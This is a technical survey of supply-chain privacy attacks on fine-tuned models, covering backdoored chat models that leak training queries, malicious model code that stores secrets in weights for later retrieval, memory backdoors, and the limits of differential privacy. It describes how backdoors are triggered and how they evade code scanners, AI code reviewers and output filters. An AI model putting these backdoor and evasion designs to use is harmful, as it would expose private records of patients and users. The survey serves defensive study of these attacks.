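| Untampered | 9.1% | 4.6% |
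| Backdoor with an instruction in ordinary English | 39.6% | 26.7% |
| Backdoor with a meaningless instruction | 35.9% | 6.2% |

If the secret instruction is in ordinary English, a plain request with a similar meaning recovers about a third fewer queries than the instruction itself, but still more than five times as many as from an untampered model, so the victim would have reason to suspect a backdoor. If the instruction is meaningless, a plain request recovers hardly more than it would from an untampered model. The attacker loses little by choosing a meaningless instruction, so passing a test with plain requests is almost no evidence that a model has no backdoor. The test is still worth running before the service opens, because an untampered model that reveals 4.6% of its training queries to anyone who asks also has a problem.

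### Longer fine-tuning and other precautions

Longer fine-tuning made this backdoor more effective, whereas it may erase an integrity backdoor. Zhang and colleagues found that both match ratios generally rose as the victim increased fine-tuning from one epoch to ten, levelling off after seven or eight. The best-of-ten ratio for Qwen2.5-7B reached 87.4%. Longer training makes the model memorise the queries better and barely affects its response to the secret instruction, which is unlike anything in the victim's data.

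However, ten epochs on 5,000 samples is only about 1,050 training steps at the batch size used. The backdoor might fade if a victim trained for one epoch on a million conversations, which would take about 20,000 steps.

LoRA weakened the attacks on partly known records but gave little protection here. For Qwen2.5-7B, the mean match ratio was 30.6% with LoRA and 29.8% with full fine-tuning. For Llama3.1-8B, it was 40.0% with LoRA and 43.3% with full fine-tuning. Compressing the finished model to 8 bits per weight didn't help either.

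Safety training had a small effect. When the victim added 1,000 examples of refusing harmful requests, Llama3.1-8B refused 11.9% of the extraction requests, up from 1.8%. An attacker could make up for this by sending more requests and discarding the refusals. DP-SGD stopped the extraction but ruined the model's accuracy (see the section on differential privacy).

Zhang and colleagues argue that most published defences against backdoors don't apply. Many look for inputs that contain something odd, but the victim's data contains no trigger. Others try to unlearn a trigger, which the victim would first have to find. Zhang and colleagues also rule out blending the tampered model's weights with a clean model's, because the victim has no clean model trained on the supplier's data. That seems hasty, because if the supplier started from a well-known model, the victim could download the official release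 and try blending with that. The researchers didn't test this, and it might not work.

### How the attacker finds the stolen model's descendants

An attacker who releases a model on a public hub doesn't know who will use it. Many companies name the model they started from, but a hospital might not.

Zhang and colleagues solve this with a second backdoor. The supplier adds about 50 training examples that pair a made-up input with a made-up reply, neither of which would occur in normal use. To check whether a chatbot was built on the tampered model, the attacker sends the input and looks for that reply.

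Models fine-tuned on Dolly from the tampered Qwen2.5-7B gave the reply 99 times out of 100, and those from Llama3.1-8B gave it 81 times. Models without this backdoor never did. Adding it made little difference to how much data the attacker could extract. In the terms used earlier, it is an integrity backdoor, though harmless in itself. An attacker can check each service with a few short messages, and so could try hundreds of chatbots and run the more demanding extraction only on those that give the reply.

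### Re-runs in 2026

Furukawa and Oprea repeated the attack in September 2026 as a baseline for their own attack. They used about 5,000 training records and computed the loss on all tokens, as Zhang and colleagues had. The table gives the share of queries recovered almost word for word when fine-tuning started from a benign model and when it started from a backdoored one. OpenMathInstruct contains maths problems, and AceReason contains maths and coding problems.

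| Model | OpenMathInstruct | AceReason | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.84% → 3.89% | 1.19% → 0.99% | 2.22% → 1.04% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.31% → 0.53% | 1.90% → 2.21% | 2.16% → 2.34% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 1.85% → 2.22% | 1.21% → 4.52% | 3.06% → 5.74% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.38% → 2.30% | 1.84% → 0.22% | 2.04% → 1.16% |

The backdoor helped in six of the twelve cases and hurt in the rest. Even the best result was far below the original ones, although Furukawa and Oprea also counted near matches.

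The long problems in the first two datasets are harder to reproduce, but that can't explain the poor results on Finance, which Zhang and colleagues had also used. The number of requests is probably not the main reason either, because Furukawa and Oprea collected about 20,000 replies on Finance, more than the 15,000 that had been enough to recover two fifths of Dolly.

Two other differences seem more important. Furukawa and Oprea started from models that their makers had already fully trained for chat, which may make a new behaviour harder to train in. They also fine-tuned for three epochs, because the loss on held-out data had stopped improving by then. Zhang and colleagues trained for five, and in their results leakage grew with each extra epoch. Baselines also often get less careful tuning than the methods they are compared with.

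The re-run suggests that the attack's success depends on details the supplier doesn't control, though it doesn't refute the original result. If the victim stops training when the validation loss stops falling, the model may leak a few per cent of the queries rather than three quarters.

The attack recovered no random-looking secrets such as access keys in the tests reported in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*.

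## Theft by code shipped with the model

An attacker who supplies code as well as weights can steal even randomly generated access keys. Standard libraries include the code needed to run common designs such as Llama, but a model with a new kind of attention layer or an unusual way of preparing its input often needs code that its maker wrote and published with the weights.

This code turns each batch of records into predictions, so it runs at every step of fine-tuning. At the hospital, every patient note would pass through it. A supplier who tampers with the code therefore controls part of the training computation as well as the starting weights. The code can search every batch for what the attacker wants, whereas a data trap captures only records that happen to activate it.

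If the code can reach the internet, it can send the notes directly to the attacker. Hiding them in the model makes sense when the victim trains on a machine with no outside connection, as a careful hospital might, because the finished model is then the only thing that leaves the machine.

### Training code that hides data in the model

*Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) measured how much data a training program can leak from an isolated machine through the model it produces. The victim runs someone else's training program, checks that the resulting model is accurate, and then publishes it or offers it through an API. The program can read all the training data but can't communicate with anyone.

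"Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much" tests three ways for malicious training code to hide training data in a model's weights, where an attacker with white-box access can read it. The code could train the model normally and then overwrite the last bits of each weight with compressed training data. In the paper's models, which stored weights as 32-bit numbers, the last 18 to 22 bits hardly affected the predictions. The code could also add a term to the loss that makes the weights resemble the pixel values of training images. Or it could use a similar term to control the weights' signs, with a positive weight standing for 1 and a negative one for 0.

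Song and colleagues' other method works through an API that returns only a label. The program adds artificial inputs to the training set, with labels that encode private data. The attacker can later generate the same inputs, submit them and read the data from the labels returned. With a model that sorts faces by gender, each query reveals one bit, so a greyscale face of 50 by 50 pixels, at 4 bits per pixel, takes 10,000 queries. Song and colleagues recovered 17 faces with 170,000 artificial inputs, and the model's accuracy fell by half a percentage point.

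The table shows results for CIFAR-10, using a network with 460,000 weights that normally reached 92.9% accuracy.

| Where the program hides the data | Access | Data recovered | Average pixel error, out of 255 | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last bits of each weight | White-box | 8.3 million bits, enough for about 340 uncompressed colour images | 0 | −0.14 |
| Values of the weights | White-box | 455 greyscale images | 29.9 | −1.80 |
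| Signs of the weights | White-box | 56 greyscale images | 3.5 | −0.58 |
| Labels of artificial inputs | Black-box, labels only | 50 greyscale images | 8.1 | −1.41 |

Larger models can hold more stolen data. A text classifier with 2.6 million weights stored 70% of a collection of about 11,000 newsgroup posts in the least significant bits of its weights, with almost no change in accuracy.

Converting the finished weights to bfloat16, a 16-bit format that many language models now use, would remove the last 16 bits of each weight and make the data stored there unreadable, but it would not change the signs.

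### Retrieving stored samples by number

Luzon, Amit and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks*, train a model to return its training samples on request. Their attacker runs the server in a federated learning project and sends the clients altered training code. The code gives the model a second task besides the victim's own. When the input encodes an index number, the model has to reproduce the sample with that number. Training then minimises

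$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{memory}},$$

where the second loss measures how far the model's output is from the stored sample, and $\lambda$ sets how much this counts. The attacker later goes through the index numbers in order. Numbers beyond the last stored sample produce noise, so the attacker doesn't have to know in advance how many samples the model holds.

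An image classifier has too few outputs to return a whole image at once, so the model returns it in pieces. A classifier with 100 classes outputs 100 scores, which can represent a patch of 10 by 10 pixels in one colour channel. For CIFAR-100, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels, the attacker collects nine patches in each of three colour channels, or 27 replies per image. The attack only works if the interface returns the scores as well as the predicted label.

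How many images a model could store depended heavily on its design. These are results for CIFAR-100, with structural similarity to the originals (1 means identical):

| Model | Images stored | Similarity | Accuracy, clean → tampered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic convolutional network | 100 | 0.83 | 61.1% → 61.5% |
| VGG-16 | 200 | 0.72 | 65.2% → 63.3% |
| Vision transformer | 2,000 | 0.98 | 71.4% → 61.9% |
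| Vision transformer | 5,000 | 0.92 | 71.4% → 62.2% |

With 15,000 images, similarity for the vision transformer fell to about 0.7. Training on this dataset also ran for up to 500 epochs, far longer than most fine-tuning.

Luzon and colleagues claim that the attack leaves the shared model's accuracy unchanged, which is consistent with a drop of more than nine points in the targeted client's model. The server targets one client per round and leaves that client's update out of the average, so the damage never reaches the other clients. A hospital that fine-tuned a model by itself with the same code would be left with a less accurate model.

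Models that produce images are more exposed. A segmentation model labels every pixel of a scan, so its output is as large as its input and it can return a whole image in one output. Luzon and colleagues extracted a complete medical segmentation dataset of about 3,000 brain scans, and the model's performance fell by only 3%.

The researchers also tested Flan-T5-large, a language model with 783 million weights. It stored 10,000 programming exercises, and a second AI model judged that 96% of the returned programs did the same thing as the originals. The index number contains no information about the exercise, so the model can't have worked out the answers afresh. Its accuracy on its ordinary programming tasks fell from 31% to 28%. Recovery was much weaker for general instructions, with only 27% of 5,000 stored answers coming back nearly perfect. The researchers describe recovery as exact, which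 overstates these results.

The requests don't look like normal use, and a simple statistical filter detected the more conspicuous image triggers almost perfectly. For language models, the researchers suggest removing random-looking strings from prompts.

### Why rare, random strings are hard to steal through weights alone

A memory backdoor stores whole records. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (April 2026) describes an attack that targets short secrets within records, such as phone numbers, card numbers and API keys (strings that let a program use a private service).

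Attacks through weights alone are bad at stealing random keys. Most of them get a model to continue from a familiar opening, but a random key can follow almost any words. Its first characters don't help to predict the rest, so the model has to memorise the whole key. In the email collection that the researchers used, private details made up about 0.37% of the tokens. The model gets very little training on a key that appears only once, and updates on other text soon overwrite what it learned. If the model does output a plausible key, the attacker can't tell whether the model invented it.

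These obstacles can sometimes be overcome. Panda and colleagues extracted random 12-digit numbers by poisoning the training text, but each number appeared twice, and the attack usually failed when the attacker knew nothing about the surrounding text.

### How the code finds and stores a secret

In this attack, the supplier publishes a pretrained model and the code that defines it, with all the malicious logic in the code. The victim writes the training script, prepares the data, trains offline, then offers the model through an API that returns only text.

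The supplier's code checks the tokens in each batch for the features of a phone number, a key or another kind of secret. It assigns each secret it finds a retrieval key, an identifier from a series that the attacker can regenerate later. It creates an extra training example with the retrieval key as the question and the secret as the answer, and trains the model on this example several times alongside the victim's data.

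In a test on medical questions, the attacker recovered 99.75% of the secrets with the repetition and none without it. An attacker who has tampered only with the weights cannot make the model train on a particular key again.

The stored answer also includes a check value calculated from the secret and its retrieval key. The attacker repeats the calculation for each reply and discards any reply where the values don't match. In the email tests, no invented secret passed the check. It rejected at most 2.7% of replies with a correct secret, because the model no longer reproduced the check value correctly.

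### Recovery rates

The public datasets had few real secrets left, so the researchers planted fake ones, called canaries. They put about 170 credentials into programming exercises, 400 phone numbers and other personal details into patients' questions to doctors, and 850 into business emails. They counted a secret as recovered only if every character of the secret and its check value was right. The last column compares the model's score on its main task with that of a model fine-tuned with clean code.

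| Model and fine-tuning method | Task | Secrets recovered | Relative change in main-task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Programming | 98.4% | −1.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Medical answers | 100% | −2.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Email subject lines | 99.1% | −2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | All three | 99.5–100% | −3.3% to +1.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, LoRA | All three | 99.9–100% | −3.9% to −1.0% |
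| Mistral-7B, LoRA | All three | 98.8–100% | −6.0% to −0.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, full fine-tuning | Medical answers | 100% | −0.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, QLoRA | Medical answers | 90.4% | −1.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA with the last eight blocks frozen | Medical answers | 99.8% | −6.1% |

LoRA weakens several of the attacks that work through weights, but it gave no protection against this attack. Quality usually fell only slightly, and a victim who had never trained a clean version would have nothing to compare it with. Training took 13.8% longer, which most people would attribute to the model's design. The logged training loss also stayed close to normal.

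The researchers calculate that an attacker could collect the 850 secrets in the email data with about 880 queries, whereas Zhang and colleagues' attack on chat models could take hundreds of thousands. Limiting each user's requests would therefore do less to stop this attack than theirs, though someone reading the logs might notice hundreds of similar questions.

The model can store only a limited number of secrets. On the medical data, the share recovered from the 3-billion-parameter Llama fell to 66.9% when secrets made up 0.68% of the tokens, and to 17.1% at 0.82%. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the shares were 84.8% and 46.8%. If the researchers reached the higher density by planting more secrets of the same length, there would have been nearly 900 at 0.82%, and the smaller model would have leaked about 150 of them, fewer than the 400 it leaked at the lower density. A hospital whose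 notes all contain a phone number could easily have a density that high, but the code could avoid this limit by storing only some of the secrets it finds.

### What planted secrets show about real ones

The researchers used real secrets to test only the stage of the attack in which the code recognises them. They ran this code on 18,302 Enron emails that they hadn't used in designing it. It found 98.9% of the email addresses, phone numbers, postal addresses and credentials, and 87.9% of the passages it flagged contained one of these.

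After that, recovery should be about the same for natural secrets as for canaries, because the planted keys were as random as real ones. The model also learns each secret as a separate question and answer, so the text it came from hardly matters.

False matches could make the attack less effective on real data. In the same emails, only 27% of the supposed credentials and 20% of the supposed postal addresses were genuine. The code would also store the false matches, using up some of the model's limited capacity. No experiment combined natural secrets, false matches and recovery from the finished model.

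The 98.9% figure may also be too high. The researchers identified the secrets in the emails using other programs that recognise standard formats, then checked the results. Both the attack and these programs could miss a secret in an unusual format, such as a hospital's own patient numbers. A diagnosis has no fixed format, so this attack wouldn't collect it, although a memory backdoor that stored the whole note would.

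### How many models come with code

Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, looked for supplier-written code on five model-sharing platforms:

| Platform | Share with custom code | Repositories with custom code | All repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 1.7% | 36,697 | about 2.1 million |
| OpenCSG | 3.2% | 6,165 | about 193,000 |
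| ModelScope | 4.6% | 3,193 | about 69,000 |
| PyTorch Hub | 100% | 26 | 26 |
| OpenMMLab | 100% | 16 | 16 |

They put the total at around 45,000. On the three large platforms, they counted any repository that had a custom-code tag or a file with one of the usual names, so some of these models may load without the code.

The share is much higher among popular models. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* reports that nearly half of the 60 most popular text-generation models on Hugging Face required it. Many leading models have new designs that libraries don't yet support, and variants of those models inherit the requirement.

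These figures measure exposure, and neither study found a real case of this kind of theft. Siddiq and colleagues searched the code for known signs of malware, and nearly all the matches were harmless, such as markers of particular file formats. But they didn't search for code that makes a model memorise its training data.

None of the five platforms isolates a model's code while the model loads. Only Hugging Face documents automatic scanning of uploads, while OpenMMLab relies on people to review contributions. Siddiq and colleagues also read roughly 600 developer discussions and found that many developers wrongly thought the setting that permits remote code only lets the library read a model's description.

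### What each precaution prevents

Refusing to run the supplier's code stops the theft of keys described above. Hugging Face's Transformers library runs such code only if the user switches on an option. The hospital could leave the option off and still use a model like Llama, because the library has its own code for it. For a new design, the hospital would have to wait until the library supported it or choose another model.

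Leaving the option off doesn't help if somebody gets the code another way. Siddiq and colleagues found developers who avoided the setting by downloading the files and editing them by hand, which still exposes them to the supplier's code unless they check it. Leaving the option off also doesn't stop attacks that use tampered weights. PreCurious, the chat-model backdoor and data traps in a standard architecture all work with a library's official code. It doesn't protect against a compromised training library either, which is closer to what Song and colleagues studied.

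Python's older pickle format can run commands as soon as someone opens the file, so a file that appears to hold only weights can contain malware. The Safetensors format holds only data, so opening the weights is safe. However, a repository can offer Safetensors weights alongside a malicious code file, and the weights themselves can contain a privacy backdoor.

Code review failed to catch the malicious model definition in the tests. Four standard scanning tools raised no alerts. These tools mainly look for dangerous operations, such as running system commands, but the attack needs only the kinds of calculation that any model performs. Gemini 3 Pro reviewed the code 20 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 10 times, and neither identified the theft.

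The AI reviewers came close to detecting the attack. The researchers had asked for a general safety review without mentioning backdoors, because an unsuspecting victim would do the same. In the published example, the reviewer rated the code's unusual changes to gradients as a high risk and described the storage of training samples in a model definition as confusing, but attributed both to poor engineering. A reviewer checking whether the code could copy private data might have recognised the attack. The researchers accept that manually tracing data through the code could expose it.

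A code review covers only the version reviewed. An intruder who takes over the supplier's account can change the files afterwards, so the hospital should also pin the exact revision it downloads. Siddiq and colleagues recommend this, but found that some developers confused pinning with the setting that permits remote code.

Filtering the model's replies is a weak defence. Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model that screens text for unsafe content, let through 23% of replies containing plain secrets and 94% of replies in which the attack code had disguised the secrets. DP-SGD stopped the theft in one test, though malicious code could switch it off (see the next section).

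Training offline is still worthwhile because it stops the code from sending the notes away directly. It can't stop the code from storing them in the model, because the code has to run during training. The hospital will then put the model online itself, with the notes stored in it.

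## What differential privacy does and does not prevent

Differential privacy (DP) limits what anyone can learn about a single record from the finished model, whichever attack they use and whatever the supplier did to the starting weights. Most of the precautions described so far work against only some attacks. LoRA, for example, defeats data traps but hardly slows the theft of chat queries. The strength of DP's protection depends on the parameter epsilon, and a strict limit usually makes the model less accurate.

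### The definition and the training algorithm

A randomised training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

Let $D$ be the hospital's notes, and $D'$ the same notes without Mr Hall's. $S$ could be the set of all finished models that would lead a given attacker to conclude that Mr Hall's note was in the data. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the attacker reaches that conclusion at most about 1.1 times as often when the note is there as when it isn't. Any calculation the attacker does on the model corresponds to some set $S$, so the limit holds however the attacker analyses the model.

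The $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions. Liu and colleagues set it to $n^{-1.1}$ for $n$ records, which is about 0.00004 for 10,000 notes.

DP-SGD achieves this by changing ordinary training. As Feng and Tramèr describe it, each step works like this:

1. The program picks each record for the batch at random, with probability $q$.
2. It computes a separate gradient for each record and shortens any gradient longer than a fixed length $C$.
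3. It adds up the gradients, adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every number in the sum, and divides by the expected batch size.
4. It updates the weights as usual.

A separate calculation, the privacy accountant, works out $\varepsilon$ from $q$, $\sigma$, $\delta$ and the number of steps.

The starting weights don't appear in that calculation. A tampered model can give Mr Hall's note a gradient a million times longer than any other, but the program cuts it to length $C$ and adds noise in proportion to $C$. The proof covers the worst case, in which his gradient has the full length and no other record affects the same weights. *Optimal Guarantees for Auditing Rényi Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2026) notes that the guarantee must hold even when an adversary chooses the initial parameters.

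The guarantee requires the pretrained weights to be fixed before anyone uses the private data. If the supplier had already trained the model on a stolen copy of a hospital's notes, private fine-tuning wouldn't remove what the model had learned from them. If the hospital tries five pretrained models on its notes and keeps the best, that choice also depends on the notes, and the privacy loss calculated for fine-tuning doesn't include it.

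### What different values of epsilon allow

If $S$ is the set of models for which the attacker accuses a record of being a member, the definition becomes

$$\mathrm{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \mathrm{FPR} + \delta,$$

where TPR is the true-positive rate and FPR is the false-alarm rate.

The same reasoning limits how well an attacker can guess a secret. Suppose Mr Hall's note contains a six-digit code, and all million values are equally likely as far as the attacker knows. Without the note in the data, one guess succeeds once in a million attempts. With the note, it succeeds at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as often. Ignoring $\delta$, the limits are:

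| $\varepsilon$ | $e^{\varepsilon}$ | Most members found at a false-alarm rate of 0.01% | Highest chance of guessing the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.0105% | 1.05 in a million |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.03% | 2.7 in a million |
| 3 | 20 | 0.2% | 20 in a million |
| 8 | 2,981 | 30% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 22,026 | practically no limit | 2.2% |
| 50 | $5 \times 10^{21}$ | no limit | no limit |

The limits in the last column are too low because they ignore $\delta$. A common choice of $\delta$ is 0.00001, or ten in a million, which raises the limit on the chance of guessing the code at $\varepsilon = 1$ to about 13 in a million.

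The 30% figure is too high for DP-SGD, because a training run satisfies many pairs of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ and the formula uses only one pair. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues, 2026) describes Gaussian differential privacy, a version that approximates DP-SGD well. It compares the attacker's task to telling apart two bell curves whose centres are $\mu$ standard deviations apart. The paper's conversion formula gives a $\mu$ of about 1.67 for $\varepsilon = 8$ and $\delta = 0.00001$. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the attacker could then find about 2% of members. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the two methods give nearly the same answer.

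Differential privacy protects individual records, and a record is usually one note rather than one patient. If a patient has eight notes in the data, removing them all means applying the definition eight times, so the bound on how much the probability of any output can change rises from a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$ to $e^{8\varepsilon}$. A hospital that advertises $\varepsilon = 1$ would then guarantee that patient only $\varepsilon = 8$. It could avoid this by treating all of a patient's notes as one record when it samples and clips. Retraining also weakens the guarantee. In the simplest accounting, a hospital that fine-tunes on the same notes every month at $\varepsilon = 1$ reaches $\varepsilon = 12$ within a year.

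### A membership backdoor that comes close to the limit

The privacy accountant computes $\varepsilon$ for an attacker who can read the noisy gradients from every step. Someone who sees only the finished model has much less information, so many developers assumed that real leakage would be far below the limit and accepted large values of $\varepsilon$. Feng and Tramèr cite a production system with a value above 8. They showed that a backdoored pretrained model removes most of the gap between real leakage and the limit.

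The attacker already holds the target record and wants to know whether the victim trained on it. Before releasing the model, the attacker sets its weights so that one unit in the second-to-last layer has a large output for the target and zero for every other input. The weights leading out of this unit then have a gradient only when the target is in the batch. The target's gradient also falls almost entirely on those weights, so after clipping, their gradient has nearly the full length $C$. The worst case in the proof therefore occurs every time training samples the target.

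After fine-tuning, the attacker submits the target and compares the model's scores with its scores before fine-tuning. The unit's output is so large that the change in scores reveals the change in the unit's outgoing weights. The attacker needs only black-box access, as long as the interface returns scores.

In one run, the victim trained for 27 epochs, or 2,700 steps, with $q = 0.01$ and $\sigma = 1$, which gives $\varepsilon = 3$. If the target was in the data, it was sampled about 27 times and moved the weights by $C$ in the same direction each time. The noise from all 2,700 steps has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2{,}700}\,C$, or about $52C$. The attacker therefore has to distinguish two normal distributions whose means are about half a standard deviation apart.

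Feng and Tramèr calculated the smallest $\varepsilon$ consistent with such an attack and compared it with the accountant's value:

| What the victim trains | Accountant's $\varepsilon$ | Epochs | Test accuracy | Attack's $\varepsilon$ as a share of the accountant's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer | 1 | 3 | 36.4% | 64% |
| Output layer | 3 | 27 | 42.0% | 73% |
| Output layer | 5 | 69 | 42.7% | 72% |
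| Output layer | 8 | 156 | 42.1% | 72% |
| Top three layers | 3 | 27 | 52.2% | 72% |

Feng and Tramèr used a small image network pretrained on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, with all the lower layers frozen. Freezing keeps the backdoor intact, because training can't change the part that recognises the target. Freezing the lower layers is common in private fine-tuning, but the result doesn't show that the backdoor would survive if the victim trained the whole model. If the victim adds a new output layer, the target also has to keep the same wrong label throughout training, and Feng and Tramèr ignored the chance that it wouldn't.

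Feng and Tramèr computed these shares from the formula for the two bell curves instead of training thousands of models, and they chose the cut-off that gives the highest $\varepsilon$. For the run at $\varepsilon = 8$, the formula puts this cut-off at a false-alarm rate of about one in ten million. At that rate, the attacker would find only about one member in 23,000, but would be about 400 times as likely to flag a given member as a given non-member. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the attacker would find about 0.7% of members. A patient is therefore unlikely to be exposed in any one attack, but the hospital can't count on the leakage being much smaller than the accountant's figure.

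The calculation also suggests why a whole record is much harder to steal. The backdoor uses the entire permitted gradient for one yes-or-no answer, while a data trap has to divide it among thousands of numbers. For a uniformly grey image with 3,072 pixel values, each value would get at most about $0.018C$ in one step, but the noise on each weight would reach $52C$ by the end of training. Clipping would also prevent the very large update that closes the trap. Feng and Tramèr didn't test data traps under DP-SGD, but there is little reason to expect them to work.

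*Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) points to theoretical cases in which hiding the intermediate models greatly improves privacy. Feng and Tramèr's result means that any such improvement must depend on assumptions that rule out a backdoored model, and a hospital fine-tuning a model from an unknown source can't make those assumptions.

### Audits from worst-case starting weights

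Auditors now use the same idea to check DP software. They train many models with and without a chosen record, attack them, and calculate a lower bound on the real $\varepsilon$. If the bound exceeds the accountant's value, the software is faulty. Ordinary starting weights give a loose bound, so some auditors craft adversarial ones. *General-Purpose f-DP Estimation and Auditing in a Black-Box Setting* (2025) describes this as a way to tighten audits when the auditor sees only the final model.

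*Optimal Guarantees* followed that method in May 2026. Its estimator kept the lower bounds close to the accountant's value even when $\varepsilon$ was small, where an audit has very little signal to detect. One audit took around 100 hours of GPU time on handwritten digits and 500 on CIFAR-10.

Some of the earlier evidence was weaker than it looked. Dorseuil and colleagues found that many auditors tried several cut-offs on the same results and reported whichever gave the highest bound, without correcting for the choice. In their re-analysis of audits from worst-case starting weights, the corrected bound was 74% lower at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 12% lower at $\varepsilon = 10$. There is therefore considerable doubt about how closely those attacks approach a strict limit such as $\varepsilon = 1$, but much less about a loose one such as $\varepsilon = 10$. Feng and Tramèr took no random samples,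 so the correction doesn't affect their figures.

*Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) proves that DP-SGD can't provide both strong privacy and strong utility against the worst-case adversary, so a hospital that chooses a strict $\varepsilon$ is likely to lose accuracy. The limit holds, up to a constant factor, whether the program shuffles the records or picks them at random. One could object that no such adversary exists for a pretrained model without a backdoor, but a supplier who chooses the starting weights comes much closer to being one.

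### What happened to the other attacks

DP-SGD stopped or greatly weakened the other attacks on which researchers tried it, including the theft of keys by malicious code in the single test described earlier. These are the results for tampered starting models:

| Attack | $\varepsilon$ | Leakage, without DP → with DP | Model quality, without DP → with DP |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreCurious, membership in PTB | 0.05 | AUC 99.8% → 53.5% | Perplexity 23.2 → 27.6 |
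| PreCurious, membership in PTB | 1 | AUC 99.8% → 54.8% | Perplexity 23.2 → 25.9 |
| Rashid and colleagues, extraction | 10 | 19 → 4 records of 500 | Perplexity 65 → 100 |
| Rashid and colleagues, extraction | 50 | 19 → 5 records of 500 | Perplexity 65 → 97 |
| Zhang and colleagues, chat queries | 8 | Mean match 50.9% → 1.0% | Maths accuracy 14.0% → 2.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues, chat queries | 100 | Mean match 50.9% → 1.3% | Maths accuracy 14.0% → 4.6% |

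The first two rows are weak evidence for Liu and colleagues' conclusion that even strict DP doesn't reduce PreCurious to random guessing. Ignoring $\delta$, the highest AUC that DP allows is $e^{\varepsilon}/(1 + e^{\varepsilon})$, or about 51.2% at $\varepsilon = 0.05$. The measured AUCs, 53.5% from the tampered start and 52.0% from the benign one, both exceed this limit, most likely by chance. The reported rates are all multiples of about 0.29%, which implies roughly 350 members, and an AUC measured on so few records can easily be off by two percentage points.

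Training with DP also gives a hospital even more reason to prefer the attacker's model. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the benign model ended with a perplexity of 68.6, far worse than the tampered model's 25.9. Noise makes it hard to learn a new domain, and the tampered model had already learned it during the attacker's warm-up.

In the untargeted extraction tests, reducing $\varepsilon$ from 8 to 0.05 made almost no difference, probably because most matches were phrases the model had learned elsewhere.

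Rashid and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 10 and 50, values so large that the guarantee has little or no force, yet extraction still fell by about three quarters. Clipping and noise can evidently hinder memorisation even when the formal guarantee is this weak. The attack still had some effect, since an untampered model leaked no records at either setting. Perplexity rose by about half in the model they tested, which they don't name. Raising $\varepsilon$ from 10 to 50 improved perplexity very little, which may mean that the training settings were partly responsible for the increase.

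In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored Llama3.1-8B on 5,000 maths problems. DP-SGD practically eliminated the leak at every privacy budget (ε) they tried, from 4 to 100, but it reduced accuracy by 67% to 91% and needed about 1.5 times as much memory and time. They don't report how the model scored before fine-tuning, so it isn't clear whether DP damaged its mathematical ability or only prevented it from improving.

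In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune four models without backdoors, each with one to two billion parameters. They planted email addresses and phone numbers in the fine-tuning data, repeating each between 1 and 50 times. After ordinary fine-tuning of LLaMA-3.2-1B, they could extract 94.7% of the secrets that appeared 20 times. With DP-SGD at $\varepsilon = 5$, they extracted none in 9,600 attempts across all four models. DP-SGD also lowered accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, from 86.5% to 73.8% for Gemma-2-2B and from 78.8% to 47.4% for LLaMA. Random guessing would score about 33%.

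Clipping without noise kept the models accurate but didn't reliably prevent extraction. Noor and colleagues could still extract every secret that appeared 50 times in LLaMA's data, and for Gemma-3-1B clipping made extraction at that frequency more successful.

A secret that appears 50 times at $\varepsilon = 5$ has no meaningful guarantee, because the total $\varepsilon$ for all 50 copies is 250. The zero result is therefore empirical, and covers only models without a backdoor and the attacks that Noor and colleagues tried. It would be risky to assume the same protection for a model designed to leak.

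### Three email addresses at an epsilon of 0.05

The most surprising result against DP is in PreCurious, where Liu and colleagues report extracting three email addresses from a model fine-tuned at $\varepsilon = 0.05$. At that setting, one record should change an attacker's chances by only about 5%.

Each address appeared three to five times in the private data, and DP protects one record at a time, but this repetition is too limited to explain the leak. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$ per record, an address in five different records has a total $\varepsilon$ of 0.25, which raises the attacker's chances by at most 28%. Turning a random guess among the 141 trillion possible addresses into a near certainty would require a total $\varepsilon$ of about 32.6, or some 650 copies. The $\delta$ allows an exception to this bound, but for 10,000 records and five copies, only with a probability of about one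 in 4,500.

A better explanation is that the attacker had already warmed up the model on the victim's own emails with the addresses masked, so the model had learned the names and wording around each gap. Email addresses are rarely random. If a message ends with the name Maria Lopez, "marialopez" is a far better guess than nearly all of the 141 trillion strings, even for a model that has never processed the address. DP limits only what fine-tuning adds to the attacker's knowledge, so it can't limit what the attacker infers from text the victim has already released.

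The exposure figures are also only estimates, and the highest would put the address ahead of about 2,900 times as many candidates as exist.

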